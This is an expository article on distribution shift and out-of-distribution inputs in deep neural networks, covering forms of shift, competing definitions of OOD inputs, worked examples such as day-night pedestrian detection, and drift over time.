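# Out-of-distribution inputs and deep neural networks: how data shifts and why model behaviour becomes hard to predict

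## Training data, deployment data and the four forms of shift

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers set the parameters by fitting the function to a sample of data, measure its accuracy on more data of the same kind, and then put it to use. In use, it often receives somewhat different data, such as photographs from a new camera, patient data from another hospital, or text written after the developers collected their sample. Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training data would rarely or never contain, though researchers have several competing formal definitions. Distribution shift can make a network's errors both more frequent and harder to predict, which matters most where errors can seriously harm people, as in medicine and driving.

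### How a network learns from examples

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the task with photographs of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and the developer wants a function that turns them into 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. A network builds this function from layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In deep networks that function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer with weights W and constants b therefore turns x into ReLU(Wx + b), and the next layer does the same to the result with different weights. A deep network has several layers between input and output; Hanada sets the minimum at two. Since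 max(0, t) is linear on either side of zero, a network of such units is linear (strictly, affine) within each of finitely many regions of the input space, which is one reason its confidence can grow far from the training data.

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, a name that *Machine Learning* (2025) traces to the logistic function of an older statistical method. The softmax function then converts the logits a₁, …, aₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

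pⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

The softmax confidence is the largest probability that softmax assigns to any class. Logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give a confidence of 88% in "cat". So do logits of 12 and 10, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the result. The confidence depends only on how the known classes compare with one another. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that it need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them.

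Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which *The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) defines as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class, averaged over the training examples. A probability of 0.99 for the right class gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This procedure evaluates the network only on the training examples, so the network's outputs for other inputs follow from whatever weights happened to fit those examples.

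### What a held-out test score guarantees

A network with enough parameters can store every training example together with its answer, so high accuracy on the training data is little evidence that it will do well on new data. Developers therefore keep some data out of training and use it as a test set.

Let P be the training distribution, the probability distribution over inputs x and correct answers y from which the training data are assumed to be drawn. If the test examples are also independent draws from P, the model's error rate on them approaches its true error rate under P as the number of examples grows. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, calculates that in the worst case the standard deviation of this estimate falls to 0.01 with about 2,500 test examples. With 10,000, two standard deviations equal 0.01, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. A guarantee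 that doesn't rely on large-sample approximations needs about 15,000 examples and is based on Hoeffding's inequality. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses this inequality to show that, for a single fixed model, the true error is less than √(ln(1/δ)/2n) above the error on n test examples with probability at least 1 − δ.

This inequality does not depend on the network's size or design, so it holds for the largest networks as well as for a straight line. It does require that nobody used the test set to choose the model. *Dive into Deep Learning* warns that developers who compare 20 models on one test set may be unable to rule out that at least one of the scores is misleading. The inequality also concerns an average, so a model can meet it comfortably and still fail on nearly every example of a rare type.

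The strongest assumption is that future examples also come from P. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption". Ordinary testing cannot show when this assumption fails, because developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same collection as the training set (Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*). Any peculiarity of the collection then appears in both sets. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, even on held-out samples, but it would have been of little use with real patients.

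### The gap between two risks

Let Q be the deployment distribution, from which the inputs and correct answers in actual use come. The risk of a model f is its average loss: R_P(f) over draws from P, and R_Q(f) over draws from Q. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate. Zhao splits the risk in deployment into two parts:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ, where Δ = R_Q(f) − R_P(f)

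A test set drawn from P estimates R_P(f) but not Δ, no matter how many examples it contains. Δ may be zero, or negative if the deployment cases are easier.

Without some assumption that links P to Q, nobody can bound Δ usefully. Suppose, as *Dive into Deep Learning* does, that the pictures stay the same but all cats now count as dogs and all dogs as cats. The change can't be detected from the inputs, and a previously perfect classifier is now always wrong. Zhao proves a less fanciful version. Let A be a set of inputs that never occurs under P but does occur under Q. Two deployment tasks can have the same correct answers everywhere except on A, where their correct answers are opposite. Their training data look the same, so any method that relies on training data alone returns the same model for both, and that model must fail on A in at least one of them.

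Assumptions make it possible to bound a classifier's error under Q. A standard bound for two-class problems, which Zhao credits to Ben-David and collaborators, is the error under P plus d/2 plus λ*. Here d measures how much disagreement among the available classifiers differs between inputs from P and inputs from Q, and λ* is the smallest sum of the errors under P and Q that any one of those classifiers can reach. Unlabelled inputs from Q are enough to estimate d, but λ* depends on correct answers under Q, which the developer usually lacks.

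### Covariate, label, concept and semantic shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that moves:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of each answer y given an input x. If the input has only one possible answer, that answer has probability 1. P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs whose answer is y. A fourth form, semantic shift, adds new possible answers.

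| Form | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, P(x) | the right answer to each input, P(y\|x) |
| Label shift | the frequencies of the answers, P(y) | the inputs belonging to each answer, P(x\|y) |
| Concept shift | the right answer to the same input, P(y\|x) | in the strict version, the inputs, P(x) |
| Semantic shift | the set of classes: inputs appear whose correct class was not among the training classes | nothing in particular |

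In the textbook example of covariate shift, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them. The correct labels stay the same, but the pixels of a cartoon differ considerably from those of a photograph.

Medical diagnosis illustrates label shift. Suppose an infection becomes more common in winter, but in every season 80% of infected people cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 1% of patients have the infection in summer, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 7%. If 20% have it in winter, the probability is about 67%. P(x|y) has not changed, but a network trained on summer data will underestimate the probability of infection in winter. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the rule of thumb that label shift is a reasonable assumption when the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift is reasonable when the input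 causes the answer. When each input has exactly one right answer, both descriptions can fit the same change.

The same book illustrates concept shift with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. A program that names the drink in a picture will be right in one region and wrong in another, even when the pictures are identical. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not detect this shift, because the inputs are all familiar. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest form for any system that learns from examples, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

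Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data, such as an image of a fox given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the usual training arrangement as a closed-set assumption, meaning that no classes exist beyond those in the data. The fox violates this assumption, so both possible answers are wrong, but softmax still divides 100% of the probability between cat and dog.

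The distinction between covariate and concept shift breaks down for the most unfamiliar inputs. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when Q produces inputs outside the support of P, which is roughly the region where P places any probability. Outside that region, every choice of P(y|x) is equally compatible with P. For example, training data that contain only photographs do not determine the correct label for a cartoon, so classifying cartoons as covariate shift relies on outside knowledge that cartoon dogs are dogs. To address this problem, Chen and Xia pair new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the labels within each pair.

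Definitions need checking in each paper because the same terms are used differently. Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as a kind of feature shift (another term for covariate shift) and uses "label shift" when the distribution of labels changes but the inputs do not. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift with P(y|x) held fixed, whereas most authors hold P(x|y) fixed. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" to cover both label and concept shift, while Zhao uses it for a change in some hidden nuisance, instruction or mechanism.

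### The form of a shift and its source

The four forms describe how a formula changes, not what caused the change in the world. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) draws this distinction between "mechanistic" and "causal" ways of classifying shifts. Shifts often come from three broad sources: the passing of time (temporal shift), a change of place, sensor or surroundings (environmental shift), and a change in the circumstances that determine the right answer (conditional shift). The last term can be confusing because *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "conditional shift" as a synonym for concept shift, which is one of the four forms rather than a source.

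The sources of shift do not correspond one-to-one with its forms. *Drift Happens* (2026) studies only shift over time, but describes its effects as covariate, label and concept shift. Hodge and colleagues describe a hospital robot that stops working with staff and starts working with patients, which changes both what its sensors pick up and what its inputs mean. Different sources can also produce the same form. Their list of causes of covariate shift includes a blurred camera, heavy fog and the export of an American car to Britain.

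Sometimes the model causes the shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts using footwear to decide on loans, applicants switch to Oxfords. Oxfords become more common, which is a change in P(x), and they no longer indicate repayment, which is a change in P(y|x). If the developer corrected only for the new frequency of Oxfords, the lender would still grant bad loans.

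The distinction between a shift's form and its source matters in practice because the remedy depends on the form, but an operator can usually observe only the source. An operator may know that a year has passed or that the cameras are new, but finding out whether P(y|x) has changed generally requires new, correctly labelled data.

### A worked example: day and night

Consider a detector that decides whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. It is right on 95% of daytime images and 60% of night images, and night images make up 5% of the training and test data. Its overall accuracy is

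0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

The operator then extends the service into the evening, and the share of night images rises to 40%:

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 81%

Accuracy has fallen by more than twelve points, although the detector is the same and no image is of a new kind, since one training image in twenty was taken at night. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* calls this pattern sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. It is a covariate shift as long as the correct label for each image stays the same. If pedestrians are also rarer after dark, P(y) changes along with P(x).

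The loss of 12.25 points equals the change in the share of night images (0.35) times the difference in accuracy between day and night images (also 0.35). Anyone who had scored the two groups separately could have calculated it in advance, but the single test score of 93.25% hid the weakness on night images. If the training and test data had contained no night images, the loss could not have been calculated from them, because they would have provided no way to measure the 60% accuracy at night.

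### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

The example also shows that a network's error rate can be predictable even when its individual errors are not. The operator can know that about 40% of night images will get a wrong answer without knowing which ones. A trained classifier normally computes a fixed function, so anyone can run it on an image and see the answer, but it is hard to predict beforehand what the answer will be or whether it will be right.

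Two networks with equal test scores can behave differently on inputs unlike the test data, just as a straight line and a cubic curve can fit the same points about equally well but diverge quickly beyond them. The behaviour in deployment then depends on which network the developer happened to keep.

Engineers often care less about a drop in accuracy than about whether the model's confidence drops with it. If it did, an operator could hand the doubtful cases to a person. Valdenegro-Toro repeated an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues that corrupts test images at five levels of severity. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew with the corruption under several methods of estimating uncertainty, which made confidence a less reliable warning on the more heavily corrupted images.

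Finally, the word can refer to how far average accuracy falls. The case for calling neural networks unpredictable is weakest in this sense. Lohn argues that they should not be called brittle, because their performance declines only gradually as inputs move away from the training data, at a rate "sometimes comparable to humans". Those tests date from 2020 and concern averages, and a network whose average accuracy declines smoothly can still give erratic answers to individual inputs.

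## What counts as an out-of-distribution input

An OOD input is roughly one that the training data would rarely or never contain, but this description leaves some cases unclear. A blurred photograph of a dog differs from the sharp photographs a classifier learned from, but it still shows a dog. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that researchers have no generally agreed definition. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that detect OOD images, found no formal definition even in the field's founding papers.

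People use at least seven criteria for calling an input out-of-distribution (OOD). The input may have a low probability density under the training distribution P, lie outside the support of P, lie outside the convex hull of the training points, come from another source, belong to a new class, fall outside the conditions a system was designed for, or make the model give a wrong answer. An input often meets some of these criteria but not others.

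### Low probability density

When inputs are continuous, each exact input has probability zero, so statisticians work with density, which is probability per unit of volume. A natural rule is to choose a density threshold so that the inputs above it hold, say, 95% of the probability, and to call every input below it OOD. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this rule can fail even when the density is known exactly.

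One reason is that density depends on the coordinates. If a reversible function f re-encodes each input x as z = f(x), the density changes to

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

When x has several coordinates, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′(x). Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Whether an input's density makes it look unusual depends on how the data is stored, even when the information is the same. Suppose each input is a single brightness value x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the dark value looks unusual. If the camera stores x² instead, the density is 2x/(2x) = 1 everywhere, and neither value looks unusual. If it stores x³, the density is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is about 6.7 for the dark value and 0.74 for the bright one, so the bright value looks unusual.

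Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen very generally. Under weak assumptions, any distribution has a reversible re-encoding that makes it uniform, so that every input has the same density. Other reversible re-encodings can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, given unlimited data, whether an input is anomalous should not depend on such re-encodings, just as a cat remains a cat when its photograph is saved in another file format. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by always computing density from pixel values, but that choice then partly determines which inputs count as anomalous and needs its own justification.

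The other difficulty is that typical samples from a distribution can have a much lower probability or density than points it almost never produces. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, yet in practice the coin always gives roughly 600 heads, because there are so many such sequences. The same thing happens with density in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian distribution in D dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its probability lies at a distance of about √D. For D = 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that distance is about 55. The density at the centre is some 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at that distance, so the centre would count as the most normal input under a density threshold,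 even though the distribution almost never produces anything near it.

Some researchers therefore accept only inputs whose log-density is close to the average for the source. This rejects the Gaussian centre, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that the test still depends on coordinates, because every input passes after the re-encoding that makes the distribution uniform. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend a ratio of two densities, p(x)/q(x), where q describes an alternative source. Re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, but someone has to specify q. If q describes random static, a rare road sign has a low density under P but an even lower one under q, so the ratio is high.

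### Outside the support

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes OOD inputs as lying outside the support of the training distribution. Unlike density, this criterion does not depend on the coordinates. But nobody can determine the support from a finite sample. An input type that occurs once in ten million cases belongs to the support but will probably be missing from a million training examples. And if a developer models camera noise as Gaussian, no image counts as OOD, because every possible image has a positive density.

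Zhang and colleagues offer a related definition for whole distributions. A distribution Q is OOD relative to P if, for every δ below 1, some region holds more than δ of Q's probability and an arbitrarily small share of P's. In other words, almost all of Q lies where P has almost no probability. Car images are OOD relative to a collection of labelled animal images. If a pedestrian detector is trained on 5% night images and then receives 40%, its new inputs are not OOD under this definition because the two distributions overlap, even though its accuracy falls considerably.

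The definition also conflicts with how the same benchmark treats blurred images. If all the training photographs are sharp, heavily blurred test photographs of dogs fall where P has almost no probability. Zhang and colleagues still count them as in-distribution because "dog" is a training class.

### Outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In one dimension it is the interval from the smallest value to the largest, and predicting inside that interval is what people usually mean by interpolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, apply the same definition to deep learning and conclude that above about 100 dimensions a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. A point is outside the hull if it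 lies farther out than every training point in even one direction, and in high dimensions there are a great many directions.

Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, from Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988). They say the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100 the threshold is about 10¹³ points. Their version misstates the theorem, which concerns whether any of the N points lies in the hull of the others. That is much more likely than one particular new point lying in the hull, since any of the N points could be the one inside.

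The correct requirement for a new point is far larger. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, prove that if

N = (d/2x)^(d/2)

then, as d grows, the hull fills a fraction e^(−x) of the ball on average. With x = 1 and d = 100, that means 50⁵⁰ points, or about 10⁸⁵, for a chance of roughly 37% that a new point falls inside. The error in the quoted theorem therefore makes the case for extrapolation look weaker than it is.

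Pixel values lie in a cube rather than a ball, and the number of points needed for their convex hull to fill a cube is smaller but still grows exponentially with dimension. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid found that the hull of random corners of an n-dimensional cube starts to fill the cube at about 1.213ⁿ corners. For n = 3,072, the number of values in each CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 10²⁵⁷ corners. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images.

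Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs, since these are not random points in a cube. They measured the share of test images inside the training hull using only some of the pixels. As they added pixels, the share became negligible long before they reached the full image. They found a similar result with a network's internal features. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they randomly selected some of a trained network's 512 features. The hull contained 90% of test images with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the training hull.

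The hull therefore fails as a criterion for troublesome inputs. Ordinary test images fall outside it and so count as OOD, although networks handle most of them well. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a network that classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The hull also contains some very strange inputs, because any average of training images is inside it by definition. That includes a double exposure of a frog and a truck, or the grey smudge produced by averaging thousands of pictures.

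Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. He argues that the number of coordinates overstates how many ways the data vary. One number is enough to locate a point on a curve, but if the curve bends through many dimensions, a point between two others on the curve lies off the straight line that joins them. Balestriero and colleagues had considered such curves and held that only the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data matters. Bonnasse-Gahot instead compressed the 128 activities in a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classification accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images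 lay inside the training hull.

The two results are compatible because they concern different representations of the same images. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that accuracy was related to how close an input was to individual training examples, but had no obvious relation to whether it was inside the hull. His experiments covered only small networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but they suggest that distance to training examples in a good representation is more informative than being inside the hull in any representation.

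A convex hull of training distributions is more useful than a convex hull of individual data points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) treats each training environment as a distribution, so the hull contains all mixtures of those environments. If the environments are day and night, raising the share of night images from 5% to 40% keeps the distribution inside the hull, but a new kind of weather may move it outside.

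### Another source or a new class

Most experiments use two datasets. Researchers train a classifier on one and count images from the other as OOD. This works for comparing methods, but it classifies inputs by their source, and two sources can produce identical inputs. Data from any two hospitals or cameras also differ slightly in distribution, so the criterion, applied strictly, could make almost everything OOD. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise "difference in distribution" as a definition for this kind of ambiguity. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and ask researchers to state which they studied.

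Most image classification researchers use "out-of-distribution" in a narrower sense, to mean "outside the set of training classes", according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). This is called semantic shift. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) uses this meaning and tests ImageNet classifiers on microscope images and on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. Neither is an ImageNet class, and the classifiers spread the images of each kind across many unrelated labels.

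The new-class criterion is clear when the training classes are clearly defined. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a well-known collection of scanned documents whose creators never published definitions of its categories. Later researchers used receipts and business cards as examples of new document types. The audit found receipts in the existing "budget" category and business cards under "resume", so part of the supposedly OOD data belonged to the training classes. Photograph collections can overlap too. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images that showed CIFAR-10 classes from one of their OOD collections.

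Whether an input is OOD depends heavily on how specifically it is described, as with a dog whose breed is missing from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro calls such a dog OOD because the missing breed leaves a gap in the training distribution. Under the new-class criterion, the dog is in-distribution if the class is "dog" but OOD if the classes are breeds.

### Outside the operational design domain

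Safety engineers often judge whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) by the system's operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work safely, such as dry motorways in daylight. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driving system not intended for snow. For that system, snowy images count as OOD even if the network handles them correctly.

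People decide where the boundary of the domain lies, so it can be written down and checked, but a network may be unable to detect it. For example, if the domain is Munich, Cheng and colleagues doubt that a standard detector could tell a street there from one in another German city. They recommend describing the domain by attributes that matter in the image, such as weather or the features of pedestrians.

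Hodge and colleagues draw the relation between a design domain and a model as nested regions. W is everything a system could meet in the world, C is the design domain within W, and M is the part of C that the model covers. Small gaps inside M, labelled B, mark cases that the model failed to learn. They illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe:

- A Chinese traffic sign lies in W but outside C. Nobody designed the detector to read it.
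- A valid European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but may lie outside M, because the data did not cover it well enough.
- Another European sign may fall into B because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign.

The detector may misread all three signs, but each needs a different remedy. Engineers can keep the car out of China or widen its design domain to deal with the Chinese sign, add more images for the rare European sign, and change the training for the sign in B. They can't tell which remedy applies just from a wrong answer on the road. For a car that can drive anywhere, C would equal W and no sign would be outside the domain, but there would still be gaps in the data and in what the detector learned from it.

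Hodge and colleagues call all three signs OOD, the Chinese one relative to the design domain and the European ones relative to the model. The term fits the sign in B only loosely, since the training data may contain many examples of it. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish a shift in the data from the limits of a model's competence. They point out that a model can fail on rare inputs even when the training and deployment distributions are identical.

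### Inputs the model gets wrong

Guérin and colleagues propose dropping the comparison with the training data and judging safety monitors by whether they catch wrong answers. Let Ω(x) be the right answer for an input x. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs where f(x) = Ω(x). Every other input is "out of model scope".

Brightening CIFAR-10 test images illustrates the difference between detecting OOD inputs and detecting inputs that the network misclassifies. The network's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. These accuracies don't determine the brightness at which the images become OOD. If an engineer counts images brightened by a factor of 2 as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects all of them, even though the network classifies four-fifths of them correctly. It also accepts all the original images, including the 6.3% that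 the network misclassifies.

This criterion is exact, and it matches what a safety engineer usually wants to know. However, it depends on the model, so an input can move in or out of scope when a developer retrains the network. A lucky guess is also in scope under this criterion, while an ordinary mistake on a familiar image is out of scope. The main problem is that nobody can apply it to a new input without knowing the right answer, so engineers can use it to evaluate a warning system afterwards but not to generate the warning. Guérin and colleagues mention a version for groups of inputs, under which a set is OOD if accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the images at factor 3 are OOD and those at factor 2 are not.

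Agreement between models can help identify out-of-distribution inputs when the correct label is unknown. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications. It instead defines an input as in-distribution only if, among other conditions, many trained models give similar predictions for it. However, models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

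*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" in a different sense. An image is out of scope if the network's internal representation of it lacks the features its predictions normally rely on. A runway image can look valid and still fail this test, in which case the prediction should be discarded even if it is correct.

### Five hard cases

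The table applies the criteria to five inputs. The road sign is valid, belongs to a known class and appears in a few training images from the same source. The cartoon, airplane and static go to a classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs and meant to classify only those animals. The last input is a photograph of a cat that an attacker has changed too slightly for people to see, but the classifier now labels it "dog".

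| Criterion for OOD | Rare road sign | Cartoon of a cat | Airplane | Static noise | Attacked photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density under P | depends on coordinates | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Outside the support of P | no | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Outside the convex hull of the pixels | almost certainly | almost certainly | almost certainly | almost certainly | almost certainly |
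| From another source | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New class | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Outside the design domain | no | depends on its wording | yes | yes | depends on its wording |
| Wrong answer | possibly | possibly | always | always | yes |

Only the airplane and the static count as OOD under every criterion, and even they may not produce an uncertain prediction or unusual internal features in the network. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither of these signs is the same thing as an input being OOD. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that distinguish those two animals, and Li and colleagues note that it may confidently misclassify an airplane.

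The attacked photograph is the hardest to categorize. Its pixels are extremely close to those of an ordinary cat photograph, and whether it lies outside the support of P depends on how much random camera noise P includes. Guérin and colleagues list three meanings of OOD in the literature: new classes, covariate shift and such attacks. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) also counts attacked images as OOD, along with badly degraded ones. Under the new-class criterion, attacked and degraded images remain in-distribution because a person would still give them one of the training labels.

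### Near and far OOD

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how close they are to the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of other everyday objects are near OOD, while handwritten digits are far OOD. Near cases are usually harder to detect. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the extreme example of "truck" in CIFAR-10 and "pickup truck" in the related collection CIFAR-100, which are separate classes but contain similar vehicles.

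Researchers have changed how they measure closeness. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), called a collection near if only the classes were new and far if the image style also clearly differed. Zhang and colleagues kept a grouping by content for CIFAR-10, but found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too varied for it. For ImageNet, they instead classed collections as near if existing detectors performed worse on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping. On ImageNet, near OOD is therefore harder to detect partly by definition.

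The same images can be labelled near or far OOD. Valdenegro-Toro, who draws on the first version of OpenOOD, lists the nature photographs of iNaturalist as near OOD for ImageNet, but Zhang and colleagues list them as far. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures distance with CLIP, a network that represents images as numbers, and adds a middle group. Street-view house numbers are at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from Tiny ImageNet, another collection of everyday objects. Even for CIFAR-10, the house numbers are the farthest collection under one measure and only moderately far under others, which take the classes into account.

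Out-of-distribution inputs are hard to define partly because an input can look like the training data but differ from it in meaning, or the reverse. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) constructs one set of images that look like CIFAR-10 but do not show its classes, and another set that look different but do. On a standard measure of visual similarity, the first set was closer to the CIFAR-10 training images than CIFAR-100 was. A single scale from near to far cannot describe an input such as a cartoon cat, which looks very different from a cat photograph but is close to it in meaning.

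### What a usable definition must fix

A usable definition of an out-of-distribution input must specify a reference distribution. This may be the training examples, the wider population they came from, or the conditions in the design domain. Guérin and colleagues observe that only the training examples are unambiguously in-distribution, so any broader reference distribution requires a judgement about what else belongs. The document audit shows why researchers need to write that judgement down. For language models trained on very broad data, even stating the reference distribution is difficult.

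It must also specify a representation for comparing inputs, such as pixels, a network's internal features or human descriptions of the scene. The choice can change whether an input counts as out-of-distribution, as it did for the brightness values and for the test images that lay outside one hull and inside another.

Finally, the right definition depends on its purpose. A biologist looking for undiscovered species wants to find new classes, not blurred pictures of known ones. An engineer who must show that a car stays within its approved conditions needs to flag snow, whether or not the network works well in it. Someone who only wants to discard wrong answers would keep most of the CIFAR-10 images at twice their normal brightness.

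## Shift over time

A trained network stays fixed while the distribution of inputs and correct answers keeps changing. Developers train the network on a mixture of past distributions, and users then apply it to a later one. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for this kind of shift, gives the example of a system that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice the actual incidence.

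### Sudden, gradual, seasonal and new

Researchers often classify drift by how it unfolds over time. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish four types. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment, as when the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought. In gradual drift, old and new patterns coexist while the new one slowly takes over. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through intermediate stages, as in a changing climate. In recurrent drift, an earlier pattern, such as holiday spending, returns.

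Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse, but they differ mathematically. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats gradual drift as a mixture. At time t, a share s of the examples comes from the new distribution and the rest from the old one, where

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − t₀)/w))

Here t₀ is the midpoint of the change and w is its duration. If w is 12 months, then six months before the midpoint about 12% of examples come from the new distribution, and six months after it about 88% do. Throughout the change, each example comes from either the old or the new distribution. In incremental drift, the distribution itself changes gradually, so halfway through, the examples come from a distribution that differs from both.

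These patterns describe the timing of a change, and most of them can produce more than one form of shift:

| Pattern | Example | Form of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Fraudsters switch tactics overnight, so purchases that used to be harmless become suspect | concept shift |
| Gradual | Paper titles about attacks on neural networks move from security to machine learning | concept shift |
| Incremental | Hairstyles and clothes in school portraits change from year to year | mainly covariate shift |
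| Seasonal | A weather model trained on autumn data receives winter data | covariate shift |
| Seasonal | An infection becomes more common every winter | label shift |
| New category | A news classifier receives articles on a subject missing from its training categories | semantic shift |
| Feedback | A lender's decisions change who applies and who repays | covariate and concept shift |

The same change in the portraits can be concept shift or covariate shift, depending on the model's input. If long hair becomes common among male students, hair length becomes a weaker clue to a student's sex. This is concept shift for a model that receives only hair length, but covariate shift for one that receives the whole photograph, because the right answer for each photograph stays the same. A network that relies heavily on hair will make more mistakes in either case.

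*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) treats new categories separately, as "concept evolution". Measurements of drift often leave them out. Yao and colleagues, for example, kept only the news categories that appeared in every year of their collection, so their results for news don't cover new categories.

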